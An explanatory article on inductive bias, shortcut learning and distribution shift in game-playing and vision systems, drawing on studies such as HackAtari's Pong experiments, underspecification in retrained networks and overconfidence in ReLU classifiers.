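# Inductive bias and hidden assumptions in game-playing and perception systems, and how distribution shift exposes them

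## What is an inductive bias, and when is it a hidden assumption?

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Every program that learns to play a game or recognise objects has one, because examples alone never determine what to do in situations they don't cover. The bias usually helps, but it causes problems when it depends on a condition that nobody has noticed and that condition stops holding.

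In the Atari game Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so its paddle's height closely tracks the ball's. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, overwrote the game's memory so that the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the learning program. The ball and the program's own paddle work as before. Programs that play the original game well do worse in this version because they have learned to use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

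### Why learning needs a bias

A program that must learn a yes-or-no answer from ten yes-or-no inputs faces 2^10 = 1,024 possible cases. If it has seen the right answer for 1,000 of them, each of the other 24 could still go either way, so 2^24 (16,777,216) complete answer tables agree with everything it has seen. For any unseen case, exactly half of those tables give yes and half give no. A learner with no preference among these tables would therefore know nothing about the remaining cases, even after seeing nearly 98 per cent of them. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general version the same way. With n possible cases, k possible answers and m cases already observed, k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and they divide evenly over the k answers in every unobserved case. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in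 1980 that this is why learning needs biases.

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s show that every learning method averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen cases across all possible yes-or-no problems, if each problem counts equally. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) recount this result in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*.

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example that makes the preference easy to notice. It uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, wrapping round after 18 as a clock does after 12. An unknown rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it also turns 0 into 0. But the rule x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fits the three observations equally well, and it turns 0 into 9. A learner cannot settle the choice by pointing to the kinds of rule that worked on earlier problems, because choosing a preference from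 past problems is itself a learning problem and the same counting applies to it.

Goldblum and colleagues are more optimistic about what this means in practice, because nearly all the problems in that equal-weight average are patternless, while real data have patterns. They arranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks as if they were pictures, fed them to networks designed for photographs, and found that the networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones. A general preference for simple patterns evidently helps a learner a great deal. Ebtekar and colleagues also favour a version of that preference, but they caution that what counts as simple depends on the language of description. In either case, the counting argument shows only that a learner must assume something, not which assumption will fail or when.

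### How game-playing programs learn

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state (the screen or the board), takes an action and sometimes receives a reward, such as points in an Atari game or a win at the end of a chess game. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action. A value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards. To discover better actions, the agent has to try some that look worse. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes one common scheme, in which the agent takes the best action it knows 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise.

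Most games have too many states for a table with one entry each. A neural network, which has many fewer adjustable weights than there are states, replaces the table and assigns states that were not in its training data to what Plaat calls "some (hopefully appropriate) value or class". The network's inductive bias determines whether that value or class is appropriate.

Tree search adds lookahead. The program examines its possible moves, the replies to each, and so on, then scores the positions where it stops. Conventional chess programs use minimax search, which assumes that each player will choose the move that is best for them. Monte Carlo tree search samples lines of play instead, mostly those that look promising.

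AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, combines this kind of search with self-play, which means training on games against copies of itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out the loop. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. Before each training move the program runs 800 simulated continuations, choosing in each state a move with a high probability, a high value and few previous visits. The visit counts then give a new set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, with a result z of −1, 0 or +1, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

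l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term of AlphaZero's loss function penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The last penalises large weights, which is an explicit inductive bias: of two networks that predict equally well, the one with smaller weights has the lower loss. AlphaZero started from random weights and trained on 44 million games of chess against itself, with no human games. Apart from the rules, its only information about chess came from positions reached in those games.

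### Where the assumptions come from

According to *The Relativity of Induction* (2020), a network's bias emerges from its architecture, initial weights, optimisation method, training procedure, loss function and more. For programs that play games or interpret images, it helps to include the parts people write by hand and group the sources of bias into four: the programmer's rules, the encoding of inputs and outputs, the architecture, and the training.

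A programmer can build in an assumption with a single shortcut in the code. Stockfish, the conventional chess program that AlphaZero played against, saves time with null-move pruning, which assumes that at least one legal move is better than passing. That is false in zugzwang, where passing would be better than any legal move, so Stockfish applies simple tests before pruning this way. Objectives can also contain assumptions. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, estimated the probability of winning, which assumes that every game ends in a win or a loss. That is true of Go as DeepMind set it up, but many chess games end in draws, so AlphaZero estimates the expected result instead.

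Encoding determines what a program can perceive or do. AlphaZero's chess network represents its choice of move with 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 numbers, one for each combination of 64 starting squares and 73 ways to move. Of those 73, 56 are for moves of one to seven squares in eight directions, 8 are for knight jumps, and 9 are for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. If a new rule let knights jump three squares forward and one sideways, no number would represent that move, so the program could not choose it however long it searched. This restriction never shows in ordinary chess. When Silver and colleagues replaced the grid with a plain list of moves, playing strength was almost the same and training was slightly slower.

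Architecture matters most in vision. The plainest network connects every pixel to every unit in the next layer. With a million pixels and a million units, that makes 10^12 weights, and the network has to learn separately for each part of the picture what a whisker looks like. A convolutional layer instead takes one small grid of weights, a local detector, and reuses it at every position:

output(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · input(i + a, j + b)

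The sum runs over a small neighbourhood of offsets a and b. Because the weights w do not depend on the position (i, j), a detector that responds to a whisker in one corner also responds to it elsewhere in the image. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows that reusing weights across positions cuts their number from 10^12 to about 4 million, and that keeping each detector local cuts it further to a few hundred. This design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

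Convolution suits Go well because the game's rules concern adjacent points and are the same across the board. It suits chess less well, since a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero used convolution for both games and lost none of its 100 chess match games against Stockfish, so a system with an awkward architecture can still play well when it has plenty of training.

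Training also introduces assumptions, some of them deliberate. The rules of Go stay the same under rotation and reflection, so AlphaGo Zero's developers turned each training position into eight. AlphaZero omits this step because it would have taught the network false symmetries in chess, where pawns move only forward and castling differs between kingside and queenside. In Pong, nobody chose the assumption the agents learned; the opponent's paddle happened to follow the ball in every training game, and the agents learned this correlation. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, make the general point that a learner sometimes has a preference among solutions that its designer never intended.

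### When a bias turns into a hidden assumption

A bias is useful when it matches the problem. Goyal and Bengio liken built-in structure to "training data in disguise". For example, a network that treats all positions in an image alike does not need examples of cats in every corner. This benefit can shrink as the amount of real data grows, and an imperfect bias is also most apparent with large datasets.

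The strength of a bias also matters. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes hard biases, which rule solutions out, from soft ones, which only rank them. His running example is a curve-fitting program that can use high powers of x, but with a larger penalty for each higher power. It draws a straight line when the points lie on one, but can still fit a curve when they don't. He reports that a soft preference for symmetry often did as well as a hard constraint when problems were perfectly symmetrical, and far better when the symmetry was only approximate or absent. Data can correct a soft bias, but only if they include cases where the bias is wrong. The Pong agents, for example, could not have learned from any number of ordinary games that the opponent's paddle might stop.

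A hidden assumption is a condition that a system needs to work and that nobody has written down or tested. Null-move pruning relies on an assumption, but not a hidden one, because chess programmers know about zugzwang and guard against it. The Pong agents' dependence on the opponent's paddle stayed hidden until researchers interfered with the paddle. Inspecting the agents had not revealed it, because maps of the pixels that mattered to their choices highlighted the ball and both paddles, roughly what one would hope to see from a competent player.

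The biases that designers build into a network can also be a poor guide to the assumptions the trained system makes. Wilson cites work which found that vision transformers, an image architecture without convolution's hard constraint, can after training treat shifted images more consistently than convolutional networks do. Convolution guarantees this consistency in theory, but in practice the guarantee is broken by aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling an image too coarsely.

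When an assumption breaks, the failure can be loud or silent. A program that accepts only an eight-by-eight board will normally stop with an error if given a ten-by-ten one, so somebody finds out at once. A silent failure is a wrong output without an error message, a warning or a drop in stated confidence. For example, the Pong agent keeps choosing legal joystick moves, but the moves are worse.

Neural networks are prone to hidden assumptions because they return an answer of the usual form for any input of the right shape. AlphaZero, for example, sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the others to add up to one. The result is a proper set of probabilities whether or not the position resembles anything from training. The probabilities might spread out over many moves in a strange position, which would hint at trouble, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that they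 will.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it encounters in use. Classical learning theory assumes there is no such difference. Goyal and Bengio point out that this assumption fits agents especially poorly, because an agent's own actions and those of other agents change what it observes next.

The simplest distribution shift, called covariate shift, changes the inputs but not the right answer for each input. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-light controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic volume changes, the counts drift away from those in training.

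The frequency of each label can also change. In an epidemic, one disease may become far more common, which changes p(y), while its symptoms, described by p(x | y), stay the same. Dive into Deep Learning uses this kind of case to explain label shift. A program that diagnoses diseases from symptoms and has learned to treat this one as rare will then miss cases of it.

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines concept shift as a change in p(y | x) while the distribution of inputs stays fixed. The same input now has a different correct answer, for instance because people have redefined a category. More training data from before the change will not help, since the old answers are now wrong.

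In games and control problems, the rules or dynamics can also change, meaning a change in the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A new rule may also change which moves are legal or who wins. The traffic-light controller can also face a change in dynamics, when the same queue of cars develops differently over the next few minutes than it did in training.

Real cases often fit more than one of these descriptions. In the altered Pong, the opponent moves differently, which changes the dynamics. This also changes the inputs, because the screen now shows the ball and the opponent's paddle at combinations of heights that were rare before. The agent's own paddle still has to be in the same place to meet a given ball, so a player who watches the ball has nothing to relearn.

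## Why do good test scores fail to reveal hidden assumptions?

Developers usually check a trained system on fresh examples from the same source as its training data. This in-distribution test detects a system that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a regularity in that source, because the regularity also holds in the test examples. In Pong, for example, the link between paddle and ball held in every ordinary game.

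### Two cues that always agree

Suppose a system must answer +1 or −1, and every example contains two cues. The core cue c is what the task is about, and the right answer always equals c. The shortcut s is a side feature, such as the colour of the background. In the training data s happens to equal c every time. The system outputs

w·s + (1 − w)·c

where w, between 0 and 1, is its reliance on the shortcut. The sign of the output is the answer and its size is the strength of the answer.

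When s equals c, the output is c for any value of w. Every value of w therefore scores 100 per cent in training and on any in-distribution test, however large. More training does not help, because training adjusts a weight according to how the error changes with it. Here the output changes with w at the rate s − c, which is zero on every training example, so w stays at its starting value.

Now flip the shortcut and leave the core cue alone.

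| w | Output when c = +1 and s = +1 | Output when c = +1 and s = −1 | Answer after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1 | +0.6 | right |
| 0.8 | +1 | −0.6 | wrong |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | wrong, at full strength |

At w = 0.8, the strength of the answer falls from 1 to 0.6. This might warn an attentive user, but the system with w = 0.2 shows the same fall and is right. At w = 1, the system fails without any warning.

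*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses the term "perfect spurious correlation" for data like these, where some combinations of side feature and answer never occur in training. More often, the shortcut matches the answer in most cases but not all, and the worse system can then score higher on an in-distribution test. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pairs an informative shape with a colour that matches the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in a shifted test. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.98, an ordinary classifier's training accuracy climbs towards 99 per cent, while its accuracy on the shifted test drops to 14 per cent. A rule that uses only the shape stays near 85 per cent on both. A developer who compared the two only on data like the training data would pick the classifier that depends on colour.

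*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for regression, where learning the side feature can lower the in-distribution error but does not do so once the two features vary independently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, in which case the most accurate in-distribution predictor has to use the ink. The marks would not be there yet in a clinic where the classifier helps to make the diagnosis.

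An average score can hide failures on counterexamples even when the test data contain some. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which the background usually, but not always, matches the kind of bird. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that, after ordinary training, accuracy was 57.3 per cent on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. The training error does not reveal the problem, because by the end of training the network has fitted the exceptions individually. These fits are fragile, though. When Kumar applied a fixed disturbance to the training images, the network's answers changed far more often on the exceptions than on the rest. Giving the examples found in this way more weight in training raised accuracy on the worst-scoring combination to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent when the developer knows which combination each image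 belongs to.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different systems that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Their first example is an epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give growth of 0.2 per day. But in the standard equations, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5 per cent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

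Neural networks have millions of these unsettled quantities. To see whether this matters in practice, the same researchers retrained networks, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They then gave the copies stress tests, each designed to probe one kind of behaviour.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. On ImageNet's test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the clean images did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated ones compared with the other copies.

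Copies with equal scores gave different answers even on the clean images. On average, two copies disagreed on 16 per cent of these images and on 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. A larger network that had first trained on 300 million other images was much more accurate, but the accuracy of its copies still varied, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on clean images and 1.9 percentage points on images with altered contrast.

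The seed explains only a small part of the damage, however. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's score by about 56 points, while the retrained copies differed from each other by a few. The copies evidently shared most of the weakness, and a developer who only looked for disagreement among them would have missed that shared part. But changing the seed samples only a few of the systems that the same procedure could return, so the measured spread is probably too low.

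The language experiment used BERT, a text-processing network that developers first train on general text and then adapt to a task. The researchers ran the general training five times and adapted each result 20 times, producing 100 systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Their test accuracies all lay between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. The stress test used sentences that mention two people, one by profession, and make clear which one the pronoun refers to regardless of its gender. The researchers measured how much each system's choice changed with the pronoun's gender, and correlated this with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.08). A developer could therefore have had a less stereotyped system without losing accuracy, but could not have identified it from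 the test score.

### Why training tends to find the easier cue

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue that many failures of this kind are one phenomenon. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on in-distribution tests but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the images by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. People use shape, but a plain, fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Convolution would have prevented this particular shortcut.

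A chest X-ray program detected pneumonia well in scans from the hospitals it had trained on, but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among some hospitals' patients than others'. When the original scans are split at random, the same tokens appear in both the training set and the test set, so using them raises the test score.

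But the network could have classified the stars by shape just as accurately, so the existence of a shortcut does not explain why training finds it. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to the network's inductive bias, which makes some solutions easier to learn than others. The loss function contributes to this bias. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Once an easy cue has brought p to 0.99, the loss is about 0.01, so learning a harder cue can barely reduce it. The usual optimisation methods also tend to fit simple functions before complicated ones.

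*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measured how strongly networks prefer simple features. The artificial training data contained several features of different complexity, defined as the number of straight-line pieces a rule needs to classify by that feature alone. After training, the experimenters scrambled some of the features and scored the networks on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Scrambling only the simplest feature reduced the score to 0.5, while scrambling all the complex features left it at 1.0. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and adding more complex features made no difference.

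Real photographs do not come in separable blocks. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody has a general definition of a feature. The paper establishes the effect rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the preference for simplicity is often helpful but can do harm when one group's examples are harder for the network than another's, even if the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

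These results are in slight tension with those from the retrained BERT systems, which differed widely in how much they used the same gender shortcut. A plausible explanation is that models learn to use a cue in almost every training run if it is much easier than the others, but the outcome depends on the random seed when the cues are closer in difficulty.

### Why stated confidence is no alarm

A classifier normally computes a score f for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula,

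p(class k) = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r)

where the sum runs over all the classes. People often read the largest probability as the network's confidence. It depends only on the gaps between the scores, not on how familiar the input is.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the problem is built into ReLU networks, a very common type. These networks use the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

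If almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are finitely many regions and each is convex. From there on, the gap between the highest score and each of the others grows in proportion to α. With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5α)), which is 62 per cent at α = 1, 99.3 per cent at α = 10, and approaches 100 per cent as α grows. This requires only that no two classes have scores with the same slope in that region, and equal slopes would be very unusual in a trained network.

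Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, so a picture cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Their measurements suggest that this limit gives little protection. They scaled up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, was 99.9 per cent confident, and then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The network was still more than 95 per cent confident on 99.9 per cent of these images.

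The CIFAR-10 network also assigned high confidence to ordinary unfamiliar pictures. Its average confidence was 94.9 per cent on its own test images, 80.0 per cent on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, and 82.5 per cent on unscaled noise. The drop was too small to be a usable warning that an image was unfamiliar, because a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of the test images would also accept 78 per cent of the house numbers.

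Not every classifier is bound to be overconfident in this way. In a radial basis function network, each score fades with distance from the training examples, so the confidence approaches an even split between the classes on inputs far from them. Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to give even probabilities on noise images and on the similar images where they found the network most confident. Confidence fell to 10 per cent on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and to 26 per cent on house numbers, but it stayed at 76 per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs in other classes.

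The CIFAR-100 result is the more worrying one for shortcuts, because an input that breaks a hidden assumption may not look unusual. In the two-cue example, the flipped input contains only values the system has encountered before. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) separates unfamiliar images that contain the shortcut but not the real object from those that contain neither. Detectors of unfamiliar input therefore have to handle both kinds.

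A developer also can't assume that confidence estimates that are accurate in testing will stay accurate. D'Amour and colleagues retrained a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two copies had nearly identical calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) on all four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type.

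### When test scores do predict performance after a shift

There is still strong evidence that in-distribution accuracy often predicts accuracy on other distributions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on its original test against its accuracy after a shift. With the axes stretched near 0 and 100 per cent, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

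For CIFAR-10 and a new test set that other researchers built by the original procedure, the line relating accuracy on the two tests accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation between models (R² = 0.997). R² was 0.996 for a similar remake of ImageNet, 0.990 for artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years, where accuracy was measured on the worst-scoring region. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line and rarely off it. Accuracy fell by a predictable amount after the shift, and the model that did better on the old test nearly always did better on the new one.

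In tumour detection, however, accuracy on familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested networks on tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is guessing, to 95 per cent on the new one. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove the variation. In wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the line relating familiar accuracy to new accuracy was different for models first trained on ImageNet than for models trained from scratch, and it fit the models trained from scratch only loosely (R² = 0.536). The linear relationship also failed to hold for random pixel noise (R² = 0.44) and for changes that an adversary designs against a particular model.

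Their simplified mathematical model helps to explain the difference. If each class forms a round cloud of points, and the shift moves and spreads the clouds in a way that has nothing to do with the classifier, then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ k · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before)

where Φ⁻¹ is the stretching function (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve) and k depends only on the shift. With k = 0.7, a model at 95 per cent drops to about 88 per cent and one at 99 per cent to about 95 per cent, so their order is preserved. The model also predicts trouble if the noise has a different pattern of variation from the images. When the researchers gave the added noise the same pattern as the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

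The two-cue example violates the main condition of that proof. Flipping s changes the data in exactly the direction in which equally accurate systems differ, so systems that all scored 100 per cent before the flip score either 100 or 0 per cent after it, except at w = 0.5, which produces a tie. The range of models compared also matters. Miller and colleagues included weak and strong models, whose differences in quality carry over to new data, whereas D'Amour and colleagues held accuracy fixed and examined the differences that remained.

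Later work has found conditions that reverse the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when noisy data is combined with irrelevant features, models that are more accurate in-distribution can be less accurate after the shift. The paper also shows that shortcut features can have the same effect.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting how well models will perform after a shift. The methods failed on datasets whose subgroups involved a strong spurious correlation. When subgroups were instead formed from single image categories, without such a correlation, five of the methods ranked the models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. In sound recognition, *SpurAudio* (2026) found that classifiers that learn a class from one or five recordings progressively lost accuracy as background sounds pointed more strongly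 to the wrong class.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), summarising recent work, describes reliance on shortcut features as quite common across machine-learning benchmarks. A straight-line relationship between systems' scores on the original test and on one shifted dataset is decent evidence about similar shifts, such as another remake of the same test set or another year of satellite images, but poor evidence about a change that removes a shortcut. Even a stress test that targets one shortcut may reveal little about how systems will handle the loss of another. When D'Amour and colleagues gave 100 BERT systems a dozen or so stress tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the systems that did well on one test were usually not the ones that did well on another.

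## What do video-game agents take for granted?

Video games suit this question because a researcher can change one detail and leave the rest alone. Such experiments have found agents that depend on an opponent's habits, an object's colour, the goal's usual location, or rewards that lead towards the goal.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Researchers had trained agents on Pong for years before anyone noticed that the agents were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues discovered this in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) by reading the rules of a concept-bottleneck agent, which must base its decisions on named objects and the relations between them. Its rule for Pong compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

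The rule works because the height of the opponent's paddle is more than 99 per cent correlated with the height of the ball. The paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.

To check whether ordinary pixel-based agents had learned the same thing, Delfosse and Sztwiertnia's team made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, but the unfamiliar look of a screen with a missing paddle could also have caused the drop. A variation called LazyEnemy, which freezes the opponent's paddle while the ball approaches the agent, is a cleaner test because every object keeps its usual appearance.

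In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) ran this test on agents trained with PPO, a common method that adjusts the policy directly. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and ranges from −21 to 21. The agents averaged 16.0 in the ordinary game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. New agents trained on the lazy version from the start reached 18.1, so the altered game is no harder to win.

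The shortcut is also unnecessary in the original game. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the concept-bottleneck agent's list of objects and retrained the agent, it played well whether or not the opponent was visible. It won by hitting steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching.

Importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles but misled observers, because such maps show only that an object matters, not how the agent uses it. The same highlights are consistent with an agent that moves to meet the ball and with one that copies its opponent.

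### Testing agents on easier games

To find out whether Pong was an isolated case, Blüml and colleagues expanded HackAtari from 50 variations of 16 Atari games to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Each variation is a copy of a game with one deliberate change.

The games' source code is proprietary, so Delfosse and colleagues change the games by overwriting their memory while they run. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Other changes take more investigation. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, but the game ignores and rewrites one of them, so only an edit to the other moves the paddle.

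Most of the variations make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Earlier tests often used harder versions, but a lower score on a harder game is difficult to interpret, because the agent may have learned the original task properly and lack the skill for the new one, as a person might. An easier game rules out that explanation, since an agent that has really learned to guide a chicken through traffic should have no trouble when the traffic stops.

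Blüml and colleagues compared six types of agent that learn from pixels. DQN and three of its descendants (C51, i-DQN and MDQN) estimate the value of each action. The other two were PPO and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. The researchers also included object-centric agents, which receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture. All the agents had trained only on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames. The researchers then tested them on variations of the games zero-shot, meaning without further training.

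Since every game has its own scoring, the researchers measured each change relative to random play:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

Here M is the agent's score in the original game, R is the score of random play, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the variation. In this study, PPO's Pong score fell from 18 to −15, while random play scored −20.6 in both versions, so the change was −85 per cent. Subtracting the random score can turn an apparent gain into a loss. In a version of Bowling with only the top two pins, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scored 90, so the result counts as a large loss.

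### How people coped with the same changes

To confirm that the variations were no harder, the researchers also tested people on 15 games, with one variation of each. Every participant practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes under test conditions, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. They earned £7 plus a score-based bonus of up to £3. The main text gives both 128 and 134 as the number of participants. According to the appendix, 160 people finished the study, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems.

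Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, in most cases by a large amount. IMPALA was the sturdiest of the pixel-based agents, yet it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the others generally lost more. These are the average scores on nine of the games, before and after the change:

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
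| Freeway: cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Asterix: different player character | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
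| Bank Heist: two banks become police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Some of these changes are tiny. People often don't notice when the shields in Space Invaders move by three pixels, yet that change cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475. But the agents did not fail in every game. IMPALA's score held up in Freeway and nearly did in Pong, and it rose enormously in Asterix.

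The reason for IMPALA's relative success is unclear. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of gathering experience and its smoother updates may have helped, but they did not test either idea. Its larger network could also be responsible. According to the main text, only IMPALA had a network of this type, but according to the appendix, the PPO agents had a similar one. If the appendix is right, network design would explain less of the difference.

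The table shows changes in score, but the people's absolute scores were less impressive. The participants were amateurs who lost at Pong by 15 points on the original and by 12 on the variation, so PPO's −15 against the lazy opponent was not much worse than a person's result. In Breakout, IMPALA lost three-quarters of its score and still scored about seven times the human average. Each game had roughly eight human players, so the human averages are imprecise. For Pong, the 95 per cent interval ran from −18 to −10 on the original and from −17 to −6 on the variation. The rise across 13 games is therefore better evidence than the size of the rise in any one game.

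People also had help that the agents lacked. Before playing, they read a description of the game and its objective. The study's sample briefing page, for Freeway, included the fact that all the cars would be stationary. People always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and no comparison group played the original twice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. These advantages don't explain away the agents' failures, since an agent that has learned to cross a road shouldn't need a briefing to cross an empty one. But they weaken the comparison as a measure of how well people and programs adapt under equal conditions.

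The game Kangaroo shows why the briefing matters. The aim is to take a mother kangaroo up to her captured joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in total, so agents tend to learn to do that. Without the monkeys, the agents lose their source of points. People knew about the joey from the briefing and went to fetch it.

In the 2024 HackAtari experiments, PPO agents trained on the version without monkeys or coconuts also scored 0. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the agents had never received a reward for reaching the end of the level. This version is easier for someone who knows the goal, but probably harder for a program that has to discover it from rewards. The Pong result is stronger evidence of a shortcut because agents trained on the altered game could master it.

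Human performance fell on two games. The small loss on Bank Heist is unsurprising because, although each robbery is worth more, the extra police cars chase the player constantly. On Ms. Pac-Man, people lost about 37 per cent relative to random play when the maze changed, compared with 87 per cent for IMPALA and 98 per cent for PPO. Blüml and colleagues suspect fatigue, since participants' scores on this stressful game had already fallen between practice and the first test. They also suggest that people had learned a safe route that no longer worked in the new maze, which would be similar to the agents' problem.

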